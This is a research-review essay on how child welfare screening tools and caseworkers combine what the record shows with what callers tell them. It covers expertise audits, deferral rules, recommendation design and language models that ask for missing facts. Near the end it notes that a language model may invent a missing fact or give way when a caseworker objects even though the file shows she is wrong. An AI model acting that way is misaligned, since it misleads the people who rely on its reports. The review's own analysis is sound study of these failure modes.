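Suppose a model estimates a family's risk of harm at 2 percent, and a caller has just passed on a child's clear account of abuse. The model has no input for the allegation, so the account cannot lower the model's confidence in its estimate. The estimate may be correct for families with the same record, if 20 of every 1,000 of them later suffer harm, but the caseworker has learned that this family is probably one of the 20.

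A predicted risk near 50 percent shows that families with the same record turn out very differently, so information outside the record could improve the prediction more. It doesn't show that anyone has that information, since the outcome may depend on something that has not happened yet, such as whether a father starts drinking again next spring.

Developers can also add a check that flags a new case if few cases in the training data resemble it. This may catch a corrupted entry or a type of family the county has rarely seen. It will not flag two parents with one earlier report, even if the father threatened this morning to kill the children, because the threat is not in the data.

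The model's confidence and its rating of how unusual a case is are both based only on the record. Two families with identical records therefore get the same results, and better software cannot change that. To find out whether caseworkers know more than the record contains, researchers need to know what caseworkers decided in past cases and what happened afterwards.

### Swapping the judgements

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) builds a statistical test on the same logic. An algorithm cannot tell two cases apart if the features it uses are identical in both, so a person who reliably can must be using other information.

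The researchers pair cases with the same recorded features. In each pair they leave the outcomes alone and toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human judgements. They count the errors in the altered data, then repeat the whole procedure many times. If the judgements contain nothing beyond the record, each one fits either case equally well, and swapping makes no difference on average. If the real judgements have fewer errors than nearly all the altered versions, the person was probably using private information. The hypothesis under test is

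Y ⟂ Ŷ | X

which means that once we know the features X, the judgement Ŷ gives no further information about the outcome Y.

A pair is informative only if exactly one case ended in harm and the caseworker rated the two cases differently. In any other pair, swapping the two ratings leaves the number of errors unchanged. Suppose there are ten informative pairs, and in nine of them the caseworker gave the higher rating to the case that ended in harm. Someone guessing would get each pair right half the time. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of right and wrong, ten have exactly nine right and one has all ten right, so someone guessing would get at least nine right 11 times in 1,024, or about 1 percent of the time.

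Caseworkers cannot pass this test just by being strict. In an informative pair, the caseworker either gets both cases right or makes one miss and one false alarm. The result therefore does not depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

Screeners can pass the test without knowing anything beyond the data, however, if their decisions influence the outcome. If the outcome were removal to foster care, which usually happens only after an investigation, even screeners who tossed a coin to decide which reports to investigate would seem to have expertise. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

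### Doctors and bleeding patients

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. A doctor decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. The standard tool for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The score does not account for whether a patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding much worse and which a doctor can ask about.

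About 42 percent of patients had a bad outcome, meaning they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days. The table compares the doctors' decisions with two simple rules based on the score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with bad outcomes who are admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
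| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The swap test suggests that the doctors add information the score lacks, although a hospital manager might conclude otherwise from these figures. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, there were 44 in which the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two did badly. The doctors had admitted the patient who did badly in 42 of these pairs and the other patient in two. Chance would produce a result this lopsided less than one time in 1,000. Both patients in a pair had the same score, so knowing it could not have helped the doctors choose between them.

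The doctors' accuracy was low because they admitted many patients who turned out not to need admission. That caution also explains why so few pairs were informative. But when they admitted only one of two apparently identical patients, they nearly always chose the one who needed admission.

The decision to admit may have influenced some of the outcomes. If a patient's bleeding stopped at home, the study counted a good outcome, but an admitted patient with the same bleed might have had an urgent procedure. Some of the 42 pairs may reflect that difference. The problem is limited because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided who needed the procedure, and because readmissions reveal some of the mistakes among patients sent home.

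### Groups that models cannot tell apart

The swap test gives one answer for a whole set of cases. An agency would also want to know in which cases its caseworkers' judgement helps, but identical records are usually too rare to show this. Even with only nine inputs, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups with identical records, and most groups had only a few people. In a child welfare model with 461 features, very few families would match, except perhaps those with no history.

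Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for larger groups whose members are effectively the same to a chosen set of models. A group S qualifies if every model f in the set satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

The covariance, Cov, measures how far predictions and outcomes rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. The models may separate one group from another very well, but within a group their predictions are almost unrelated to what happens. The researchers then check whether human judgements are related to outcomes within the group, and the method uses those judgements to adjust the prediction only if they are.

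Suppose that none of the available models can tell apart 1,000 reports, 100 of which ended in harm. Each report gets a risk of 10 percent, so an agency with a threshold of 20 percent would close them all. Screeners flagged 200 of the reports as worrying, and 60 of those ended in harm. The risk is then 30 percent for a flagged report and 5 percent for the rest, so the agency should investigate the flagged ones. Using the screeners' flags reduces the average squared error of the predictions from 0.09 to 0.08. The researchers prove that this improvement is at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, apart from a small allowance for α. In this example, the guaranteed improvement is 0.0064 and the actual improvement is 0.01.

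A test of the method compared eight leading algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But in one group of 148 images (29.6 percent), every algorithm gave a positive result for every patient. All three radiologists' readings of this group correlated better with the truth than the algorithms' did, because the radiologists recognised some of the healthy lungs.

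That is a low bar, since a prediction that never varies has no correlation with anything. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. The second cleared 20 and missed 29, and the third cleared 8 and missed 7. By number of correct answers, the first and third radiologists each beat the algorithms by a single patient, and the second did worse. If a missed collapse is worse than a false alarm, treating all 148 patients as positive would have been better than following any of the three. The radiologists' judgement did contain information, but as Shah and colleagues argue about audits of this kind, information has no value for a decision it doesn't change.

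The radiologists also had only the X-ray, so they had no private information, but they read it in a way the algorithms did not. The method finds cases where people add something, but an agency would still have to work out whether they know an extra fact or are making better use of the record. A better model might also make better use of the record, but an extra fact has to come from a person.

The same approach gave mixed results for the bleeding patients. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted them into seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further. Adding the doctors' judgement lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 among 724 patients set aside for testing, a difference that could be due to chance. The benefit seemed to be concentrated in one group. A policy that consulted doctors only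 about that group, and admitted or discharged everyone else automatically, would have caught 97.4 percent of the bad outcomes and needlessly admitted 53.6 percent of the other patients, compared with 77 percent for the doctors.

Alur and colleagues warn that this policy may be unsuitable in practice because, under guidelines, such rules should catch at least 99 percent of bad outcomes. They also chose it after plotting the results of many policies for the same 724 patients, so it would probably do somewhat worse with new patients.

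### Learning to defer

A model can also learn during training when to hand over a decision. In older methods, a model could pass on a case when its confidence was low, at a fixed penalty for each pass. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the error that the human makes on that case, and called the result "learning to defer". Training minimises the total over all past cases of

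(1 − s) × model's error + s × human's error

where s is 1 if the system hands over the case and 0 if it does not. Their example is a model that is unsure about skin cancers without pigment. Passing those cases to a doctor who is even worse at recognising them would do harm, however unsure the model is.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best possible rule when all mistakes are equally bad. The system should defer when

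P(human is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

where x is the recorded features. To teach a model this rule, they add "hand over" to its list of possible answers. For each past case, training rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct answer, and also to "hand over" if the human got that case right. The model gradually learns which kinds of record go with correct human judgements. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule.

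A simpler approach is to train the model first, estimate separately how often the human is right, and compare that with the model's accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail if the model is too simple to handle every kind of case. A model trained on two very different groups may fit neither well. If it learns to predict and defer at the same time, it can fit the group that the human handles badly and leave the other to the human.

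In both papers the human may have information that the model lacks, but the decision to defer depends only on the record, so the rule can learn only how accurate people are on average for a given kind of record. Suppose 100 reports have the same record and 10 of them will end in harm. The model closes them all and gets 90 right. In 20 of the reports, including 8 of the harmful ones, the caller tells the screener a decisive fact, and she gets all 20 right. In the other 80 she has only vague impressions and gets 68 right, for a total of 88.

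Because the caseworker's score of 88 is lower than the model's 90, the rule never defers, and the agency misses all 10 harmful cases. If she had been slightly better with the vague calls and scored 91 overall, the rule would have handed over all 100 reports, including the 80 that the model judges more accurately than she does. Handing over only the 20 reports with a decisive fact would give 98 correct decisions, but no rule based on the record can pick out those 20, since all 100 records are the same.

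Much of the early evidence comes from simulated decision-makers. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain, and Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiments used synthetic experts.

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) did apply a related idea to real child welfare decisions. They wanted to teach a model about dangers that do not lead to foster care. They first trained a model to predict screeners' decisions, then estimated whether each prediction rested on the past decisions of many screeners or only a few. If many screeners would apparently have agreed, the final model learned from their decisions. Otherwise, it learned from the recorded outcomes. One variant defers instead of blending the two.

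De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners treated some reports as high risk when a model trained on foster placements did not. Their method identified such cases more precisely, but they warn that screeners may agree because of a shared prejudice. The method also predicts decisions from recorded features, so it can learn how screeners weigh the record but not what callers tell them.

### Combining what each side knows

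Handing a whole decision to an expert wastes the model's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem that has four possible answers. The correct one depends on two yes-or-no facts, one available only to the model and the other only to the expert. Each can rule out two answers and must guess between the remaining two, so each is right half the time. Deferral can't do better, because it always uses one of these guesses, whereas combining both facts would always give the correct answer.

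Their alternative, "learning to ask", trains one model on the record alone and another on the record plus the expert's input. The system consults the expert when the second model's expected improvement over the first is large enough, given a limit on how often it can consult them.

In a test with about 4,400 chest X-rays, asking the expert for input worked no better than deferral when the expert said only whether the patient was healthy. When the expert gave a probability for each of four conditions, asking was up to about 5 percent more accurate than deferral, but the model had to ask about 90 percent of the images. It beat both the expert and the machine working alone only when it asked about at least 95 percent. These results may be optimistic, because each probability was the share of at least three doctors who reported the condition, and a screener working alone could not supply that.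 Pugnana and colleagues leave open how a system should choose what to ask in a particular case.

Other recent work relaxes different parts of the original design. Standard deferral uses the expert's answer as given, whereas the method in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) learns to correct it. That could help with a screener who ranks families well but always overstates the risk. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) presents procedures in which two parties with different information repeatedly exchange and revise predictions. The final predictions are more accurate than either party could have made alone, and neither has to reveal the underlying facts. A caseworker would have to state a probability and keep revising it, which is a lot to ask in a discussion of five to ten minutes.

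The caseworker could instead decide when to hand over to the model, since she can see her own private information. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement and shows that the best model for it may differ greatly from the model that performs best alone. For example, if people never let a travel-booking program arrange their business trips, its designers should make it as good as possible at personal trips, even if it gets worse at business ones. In the paper's basic model of delegation, people correctly judge whether they or the machine would do better in each kind of case they see. The bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study mostly lacked that skill, since nine in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

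An agency can estimate what its caseworkers could add before choosing any of these designs. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) compare the best results possible using the model's predictions alone with the best possible using the predictions and the human decisions together. As with boundary regret, knowledge that never changes the best action adds nothing to the estimate. The difference between the two results is an upper limit on what caseworkers could add, because real teams rarely make perfect use of the information they have.

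### Judgements made before seeing the score

All these methods need records of what caseworkers thought and what later happened. The judgements should be recorded before the caseworkers see the score. A screener who has just seen a score of 17 is more likely to rate two families with that score the same way, even if she would otherwise have told them apart. Her private information is then missing from the data, and the swap test may not detect it. A deferral rule trained on such records would also overrate her unaided judgement in cases where she had copied the model.

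Decisions from before a tool's launch avoid this problem, but they go out of date as staff and practice change. Agencies whose staff form a view before they look at the score, as in Allegheny and Douglas County, could easily save that first view. Selective labels make outcomes harder to get, although hospital records help.

An agency would need a large but not impossible number of matched pairs. Suppose the families in these pairs have a 10 percent risk of harm and screeners would investigate 30 percent of them. If the screeners were guessing, about 8 pairs in 100 would be informative, so the agency would need about 550 pairs to get 44 informative ones, as many as in the hospital study.

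Even with perfect data, these methods identify only types of case. A county might learn, for example, that screeners' judgement adds a great deal when a report concerns a baby in a family with no history. The tool could then defer on every such report, whether a grandmother has just described the mother's violent new boyfriend or an anonymous caller has heard crying through a wall and knows nothing else. If the two families have the same record, the tool cannot identify which screener has learned something important, or what it is.

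## How can a tool show what it lacks and draw out what the caseworker knows?

When two families have the same record, only the screener can know that one caller described something urgent. The tool's design can affect whether she uses that knowledge well. It can list the facts that the score leaves out, prompt her to enter her view, or show no recommendation. Researchers have tested a few such designs, mostly on members of the public doing tasks such as forecasting sales, and have asked child welfare workers for their opinions of other designs.

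### Guessing what the score contains

Screeners need to know what the model already includes before they can add what it lacks. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, and found that they mostly did not know what the model included. The county publishes detailed documentation of the model but deliberately tells its own staff little, because it fears they would manipulate the entries to get the score they want.

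So the staff experimented. They bet on what a score would be, and some ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person's history mattered. They learned a good deal this way, but they also got things wrong. Many thought that a report with more people on it scores higher. That is true of extra parents and alleged perpetrators, but extra children lower the score. Some thought that welfare records raised scores, although the model had not used them since November 2018. One screener said that the allegation made no difference, then added two new allegations to a report and saw the score rise. (Since 2018 the model has included the broad type of allegation, such as neglect, but not what the caller described.)

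A screener who is wrong about which inputs a model uses can easily count a fact twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this "correlation neglect", treating overlapping sources of information as separate. Suppose that 5 percent of all reports involve harm, or odds of 1 to 19, and that six earlier reports multiply the odds by four. The model already includes this adjustment and estimates the risk at 17 percent. If the screener notices the six reports and multiplies the odds by four again, she gets 46 percent and sends an investigator without having any new information.

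Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Agarwal and three co-authors, who found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight and ignored how much those predictions overlapped with their own information. They concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Any tool meant to combine the two therefore needs a way to correct these mistakes.

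### The same weight for every case

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, identify a related habit that they call naive advice weighting. People form their own prediction, see the algorithm's, and settle on

final prediction = w × own + (1 − w) × algorithm's

with the same weight w in every case, whether or not they know anything the algorithm lacks. The table shows the result for two reports when w is one half and the threshold for investigating is 20 percent.

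| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| What the screener knows beyond the record | A child's specific account | Nothing |
| Model's risk | 2% | 10% |
| Screener's own estimate | 30% | 40% |
| Best estimate | 30% | 10% |
| Average of the two | 16% | 25% |

If the caseworker averages her estimate with the tool's, she wrongly closes one report and wrongly investigates the other. No fixed weight works for both, because she would have to give her own estimate more than 64 percent of the weight to get report A right and less than a third to get report B right.

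Balakrishnan and colleagues asked participants online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction a constant weight, which increased their errors by 20 to 61 percent. In a second experiment, the researchers disclosed which facts the algorithm used, and errors fell by 25 percent, even though its workings stayed hidden. In a third, they discouraged averaging and encouraged people to depart from the algorithm's figure only because of private information, and errors fell by 34 percent.

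This is the best evidence that changing what people see can help them use private information. Forecasting sales gives clearer feedback than screening, because the true figure eventually comes in and does not depend on the forecaster's decision. But a list of inputs is easy to provide, and it reveals less than Allegheny's staff could find out by running the tool twice.

### Asking for an adjustment

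An agency can also ask caseworkers how much an algorithm should adjust its forecast for information that they have and it does not use. When an algorithm takes a person's judgement as one of its inputs, the usual approach is to ask for the person's own forecast. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) propose asking for the adjustment instead, and prove that this leads to more accurate predictions when people make random errors.

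Suppose a screener's reading of a family's records is typically off by 10 percentage points, and her judgement of how much a new fact should change the forecast is off by 3. If the errors are independent, her forecast contains both, for a typical error of √(10² + 3²), or about 10.4 points. If she reports only the adjustment for the new fact, her report contains only the 3-point error. If she made no random errors, an algorithm could calculate the adjustment by subtracting the forecast implied by the records from hers, so she would not need to report it separately.

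Percentage points are an awkward unit for such an adjustment. If the return of a violent former partner is three times as common in harmful cases as in others, it raises a 10 percent risk by 15 points but a 2 percent risk by only 4. A screener could instead estimate how many times more often she would hear this about a child in danger than about other children. Her answer would be three in both cases, and she could give it before seeing the score. Few screeners could be precise, so the form might offer choices such as "slightly more often" and "many times more often". Nobody appears to have tested this in child welfare.

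### Reminders of what is missing

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to point out "unobservables", facts that influence the outcome but are unavailable to the model. They asked 664 people to estimate the sale prices of houses, using eight facts about each house and a prediction from a model that had only five of them. The model lacked the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the building's material and finish. Adding those three would have raised its accuracy from about 70 to 81 percent.

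One group received no notice of the gap. Another received a notice at the start, and a third also saw a reminder, with the missing facts highlighted, for every house. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each, and then estimated the prices of 12 more without feedback.

The constant reminders changed how people worked, especially the 172 who had spent the most time browsing homes for sale. In the other two groups, these experienced participants tended to disregard the model. One who had seen only the first notice wrote that the model's figures had been no help, "especially since they were missing information". With constant reminders, experienced participants more often combined the model's figure with the missing facts. One described starting from the model's price, assuming it was for a house that was average on the missing facts, and then adjusting it up or down.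 Ibrahim and colleagues recommend a similar adjustment.

But accuracy did not significantly improve. Participants' estimates were closer to the true price than the model's by about $17,500 without prompts, $20,200 with constant reminders, and $15,600 with only the first notice. Among less experienced people, the single notice made estimates significantly worse. It may have made them distrust the model without showing them how to correct it. A county that mentions a model's gaps only once, in training, risks the same result.

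Even participants without prompts had learned from the practice houses that bathrooms and building quality mattered, so the reminders had little to add. Screeners face hundreds of facts and seldom learn how a case turned out, so reminders might help them more but could also mislead them more. The type of heating predicts a house's price quite well by itself, but adding it improved the model by less than one percentage point because the model's other facts already reflected most of it. Participants could learn this from practice. If a county's records have never included a fact, the county cannot check whether prompting screeners to consider it would make them count something twice.

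### Before or after the score

Asking for the caseworker's view before showing the score protects that view from an influence she may not notice. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation. While they watched, the same screener switched from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score, explaining "I have to recommend it", although the score was too low for the mandatory label. If the tool had saved the first recommendation, the county could have seen the change.

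The drawback is that people defend a view once they have stated it, as the Douglas County teams usually did when a score contradicted theirs. Teams in the Colorado trial heard the score before deciding, but neither trial compared the two orders directly. An agency might partly avoid the problem by asking for facts first and a recommendation later. A screener who has written "former partner moved back on Sunday" has less to defend than one who has written "investigate".

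### When a recommendation becomes a default

A recommendation can influence a decision without changing what anyone believes about the risk. That may be why the judges in Albright's bail study were more lenient in marginal cases when the recommendation was lenient. Judges have some protection from blame for a bad outcome only if they followed the recommendation.

Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, two researchers at Stanford, modelled this in 2022 by treating the recommendation as a reference point. Their idea is easy to add to the earlier example, in which a missed harm costs 4, a needless investigation costs 1 and the threshold is 20 percent. Suppose that a mistake feels twice as bad to a screener if she made it by going against the tool. When the tool recommends closing a report, a needless investigation now costs her 2, so she investigates only if

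4p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

When it recommends investigating, a missed harm costs her 8, and she investigates if

8p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/9.

The caseworker may learn that the violent former partner has moved back in, which raises the risk from 10 to 25 percent. She will then investigate if the tool shows no recommendation. If it recommends closing the report, she will close it, even though she fully understands the danger.

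Automation bias is a different problem. The 27 radiologists became less accurate when an AI system's suggestions were wrong, apparently because the suggestions affected what they saw in the images. Training them to look for errors might help, but it would not help the screener in the example, who needs to face fewer consequences for disagreeing. Some Allegheny staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they had followed the high-risk default against their own judgement, knowing that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode it.

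### Leaving the recommendation out

A tool can avoid setting a default by withholding some recommendations. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) study an algorithm that can recommend either of two actions or make no recommendation. They assume that recommending an action never turns people away from it. Under this assumption, a person in any given case either follows the recommendation or would do the same thing regardless of it.

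The tool's best recommendation may therefore differ from the decision it should make alone. Take 100 reports with the same record, 12 of which would end in harm. On its own, the tool should close them all, since 12 percent is below the threshold for investigating. But suppose that in 70 of these reports, including 2 of the harmful ones, the caller tells the screener enough that she decides correctly whatever the tool recommends. In the other 30 she is unsure and follows the tool. The recommendation affects only those 30, and 10 of them would end in harm. That risk of 33 percent is above the threshold, so the tool should recommend investigating. Investigating all 30 would mean 20 needless investigations, while closing them would miss 10 cases of harm, which count as much as 40 needless investigations.

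McLaughlin and Spiess tested several algorithms in an online experiment in which people made 25 hiring decisions about hypothetical applicants. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they follow advice only when uncertain. They did better with it than people without help, and better than the best algorithm alone. Such results are uncommon. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 studies, and the person with an algorithm did best in only 16 of them.

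The method is risky if the designers are wrong about how people behave. A screener who followed every recommendation in the example would investigate all 100 families, for a loss of 88, compared with 48 for closing every report. Managers would also have to explain why the tool recommends investigating families whose estimated risk is below the agency's threshold. Showing no recommendation is easier to defend, and McLaughlin and Spiess cite work by Noti and Chen in which withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they received. The agency would still need past decisions and outcomes to learn where screeners do better without a recommendation.

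### Ranges, warnings and rival scores

Developers often propose showing how uncertain a prediction is. In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) discussed ten design ideas with 12 screeners and supervisors in Allegheny. One idea was a sketch of the score with a probability curve over it. Some participants thought a wide curve would make them read the file more closely. One misread the curve as showing whether investigators had confirmed the earlier reports. Others said they would look only at the peak, or that the curve would confuse them.

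The staff preferred to be warned that a case was unusual and given the reason, such as "no perpetrator listed". One screener remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems who had been treated in another county. The records were missing, so the score was low, and staff had to recognise the danger themselves. A screener who sees which records are missing knows what to ask about, whereas a wide range only gives her a reason to be careful. But the staff were giving opinions on sketches, and the researchers did not measure whether any of the designs improved decisions.

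*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a much larger experiment, covering 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. The uncertainty in the title arises because equally accurate models can disagree about the same person, and admissions officers did not see any measure of it. The researchers built two such models from slightly different historical data, and the models put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the models, chosen at random. A more favourable score barely changed an applicant's chance of admission, even when the models disagreed substantially.

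So the officers did not pass on arbitrary differences between models to the applicants. But officers who ignored every score, including the informative ones, would have produced the same result. The score also predicted the university's admissions decisions, so it may have added little for an officer who had the whole application in front of her. The university used no cut-offs and attached no default to the score, which probably explains part of the contrast with Albright's judges. This suggests that an agency worried about undue influence should look first at the rules it attaches to a score, such as cut-offs or defaults.

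### Changing the inputs and explaining why

The most popular of the ten ideas would let workers remove facts from the calculation. All eight staff who saw it expected it to help. They wanted to exclude, for instance, dead relatives or a father's prison term from ten years ago. Some suggested showing the supervisor both the original and the adjusted score, with a written explanation.

That would turn private information into something another person can review, but the adjusted number could mislead. The model's developers fitted all the weights together, so each weight depends on the other facts being present. Deleting the father's record gives the score for a family that never had such a record, not for one whose father has a record but has lived quietly for ten years. A worker could also delete only the facts that count against the decision she wants. It would be safer to leave the score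 alone and record the objection next to it.

Allegheny already requires staff to give a written reason when they override the high-risk default, partly to make them reflect and partly to collect feedback on the tool. Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that the task was tedious and that they seldom heard back. The replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right, and some staff stopped giving feedback. Because only disagreement requires writing, staff also have an incentive to agree. An agency could reduce that incentive by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements, and by telling staff what it changed in response to their reasons.

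Writing reasons down can also distort them. Holstein and colleagues cite research in which people who had to state their criteria switched to ones that were easier to put into words but less reliable. For example, a screener who has rightly noticed that a child's story sounds rehearsed may write about an untidy kitchen instead, because it is easier to describe.

### Prejudice and the right to reply

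Asking caseworkers to use what the data do not show also invites them to use their prejudices. There is evidence of this among judges, who have overridden low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Holstein and colleagues warn that prompts could make this worse when the missing fact is an impression of a person, because people are less accurate at reading those whose backgrounds differ from their own. A family also cannot answer a claim that nobody has written down.

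Keeping such knowledge out would not make the process fair, though, because families cannot easily contest a score either. Kawakami and colleagues describe a report that seemed to score high mainly because the records included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The screener knew this, and staff overrode the score. Some staff also used the tool to check their own judgement. One said it helped when they might be reacting to a dirty house more out of moral judgement than concern for safety.

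When caseworkers record a specific reason, others can check it and challenge it if it is false. If the file states that a former partner has moved back in, a supervisor can call the grandmother, and the family can later show an investigator or a court that he lives elsewhere. The family's response usually comes too late to prevent the first visit, because families rarely know about a report when staff screen it. Agencies also generally keep the caller's name confidential.

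Recorded reasons are much less useful for detecting unequal treatment when the reasons are true but staff look for them selectively. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white families have the same score, and a violent former partner has moved back in with 20 families in each group. A screener asks about former partners in every call about a Black family but in only half the calls about white families. She will record about 20 reasons to investigate Black families and 10 to investigate white ones. Every reason is true, so an auditor who checks the files one by one will find nothing wrong, but about 10 white families whose children are in the same danger will get no visit. The agency could discover this by comparing the reasons recorded for Black and white families with the same score, and could largely prevent it by having screeners ask every caller the same question.

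Some of a caseworker's impressions cannot be put in a form that anyone could check. An agency could let such an impression justify asking another question, but not let it justify a decision on its own. Allegheny's supervisors can already send a report back so that the screener can phone the caller again. If a mother sounded evasive, the screener can ask who else lives in the house. A supervisor can then verify the answer, and the family can dispute it.

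## Can language models be trained and tested to ask for missing facts?

A language model can ask who else lives in the house, which a risk score cannot do because its list of inputs is fixed. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It can read the allegation that the Colorado tool never received, find that nobody recorded where the violent former partner is living, and ask the screener.

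Asking for missing facts partly solves the problem of two families with identical records. A language model still cannot tell which screener has learned something important. But its training text covers many situations, so it may detect that the file lacks a fact that usually matters. It can then ask both screeners the same question and get different answers.

A language model can also go wrong in ways that a score cannot. It may fill the gap with a guess, such as that the partner has moved out, because many similar accounts continue that way. It may also change its answer as soon as a caseworker or supervisor objects, even if the file shows that she is wrong, whereas a score of 17 stays at 17 whoever disagrees.

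### Summaries of barring referrals

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) keeps lists of the almost 110,000 people it has barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Employers in these fields must legally refer staff who may pose a risk, and a DBS caseworker reads the evidence and decides what to do.

The caseworker now gets a language model's summary along with the evidence. Illingworth's *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026) quotes the transparency record that the government published for the summary tool in October 2026. When a caseworker first opens a referral that came through the online portal, the software attaches a summary in which each point cites a document. One model writes the text, another captions images and a third searches the documents. About 16 staff use the tool for triage, the first look at a case. They handle roughly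 1,200 cases a month and still make every decision.

The DBS tried the tool on invented data, then 15 redacted training cases, then about 140 real ones. It has published no accuracy figure. The record lists over-reliance as a risk, and the proposed remedies are training, guidance, management oversight, quality checks and a rule that staff must read the source documents. Automated checks also test whether the passages the software retrieved support each statement in the summary. Illingworth points out that a summary could pass those checks and still leave out a page the software never retrieved.

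Such checks also cannot reveal a document that the employer never sent. In *How to make a good quality barring referral*, the DBS asks employers for a full dated chronology, first-hand witness statements and the victim's own complaint or statement. A language model could compare each referral with that list and alert the caseworker if, for example, the only witness account is second-hand. Illingworth does not mention such a feature when describing the tool.

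The Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a similar tool to summarise interviews. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), Illingworth reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked, or 22 percent, failed. The department has not published its marking form, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the failures were. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) reports that the department's experts checked 0.3 percent of the summaries generated between April and July and found higher error rates than in the pilot.

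### When a model has the option to ask

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would ask for facts they needed. The test used multiple-choice medical exam questions, each describing a patient. One program, playing the doctor, saw only the patient's age, sex and main complaint. Another, playing the patient, had the full record and used it to answer the doctor's questions. At each turn, the doctor program could ask the patient program a question or commit to an answer to the exam question.

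The model GPT-3.5 answered 55.8 percent of the main set of questions correctly with the full record and 45.6 percent with only the opening facts. When the researchers let it ask questions, its accuracy fell further, to 42.2 percent. Across all the models tested, letting them ask questions lowered accuracy by an average of 11.3 percent in relative terms.

In most cases the models asked nothing. When they did ask, they often repeated questions or requested details that the record did not contain, and they made poor use of the replies. Deleting GPT-3.5's repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as an ordinary paragraph raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, to slightly above its score when it asked no questions. So the model had obtained some useful facts but had trouble using them when they were scattered through a dialogue.

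The best version rated its own confidence on a five-point scale before each turn, wrote down its reasons, and averaged three attempts. It asked more questions and reached 50.2 percent, which closed about half the gap to the full record.

A model may fail to ask for a missing fact because it doesn't realise that something is missing, or because it can't work out what. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests only whether models can work out what is missing. It removes one necessary fact from each problem and gives the model a list of questions to choose from. In a simple case, Janet eats one of her eggs and the model must say how many are left, so it needs to ask how many she had to begin with. The table shows how often four models chose a right question.

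| Model | School maths | Logic | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 91% | 50% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 85% | 37% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91% | 30% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 27% | 24% |

The school maths problems had between three and four variables on average, and the logic problems had 38. A case file full of people, dates and allegations is more like the logic problems. When the researchers kept only the logic problems that a model could solve once they restored the missing fact, its score hardly changed, so being able to solve the complete problem didn't help much. All four models are now old, though, and a simple search program solved nearly every logic problem, so newer models may well do better.

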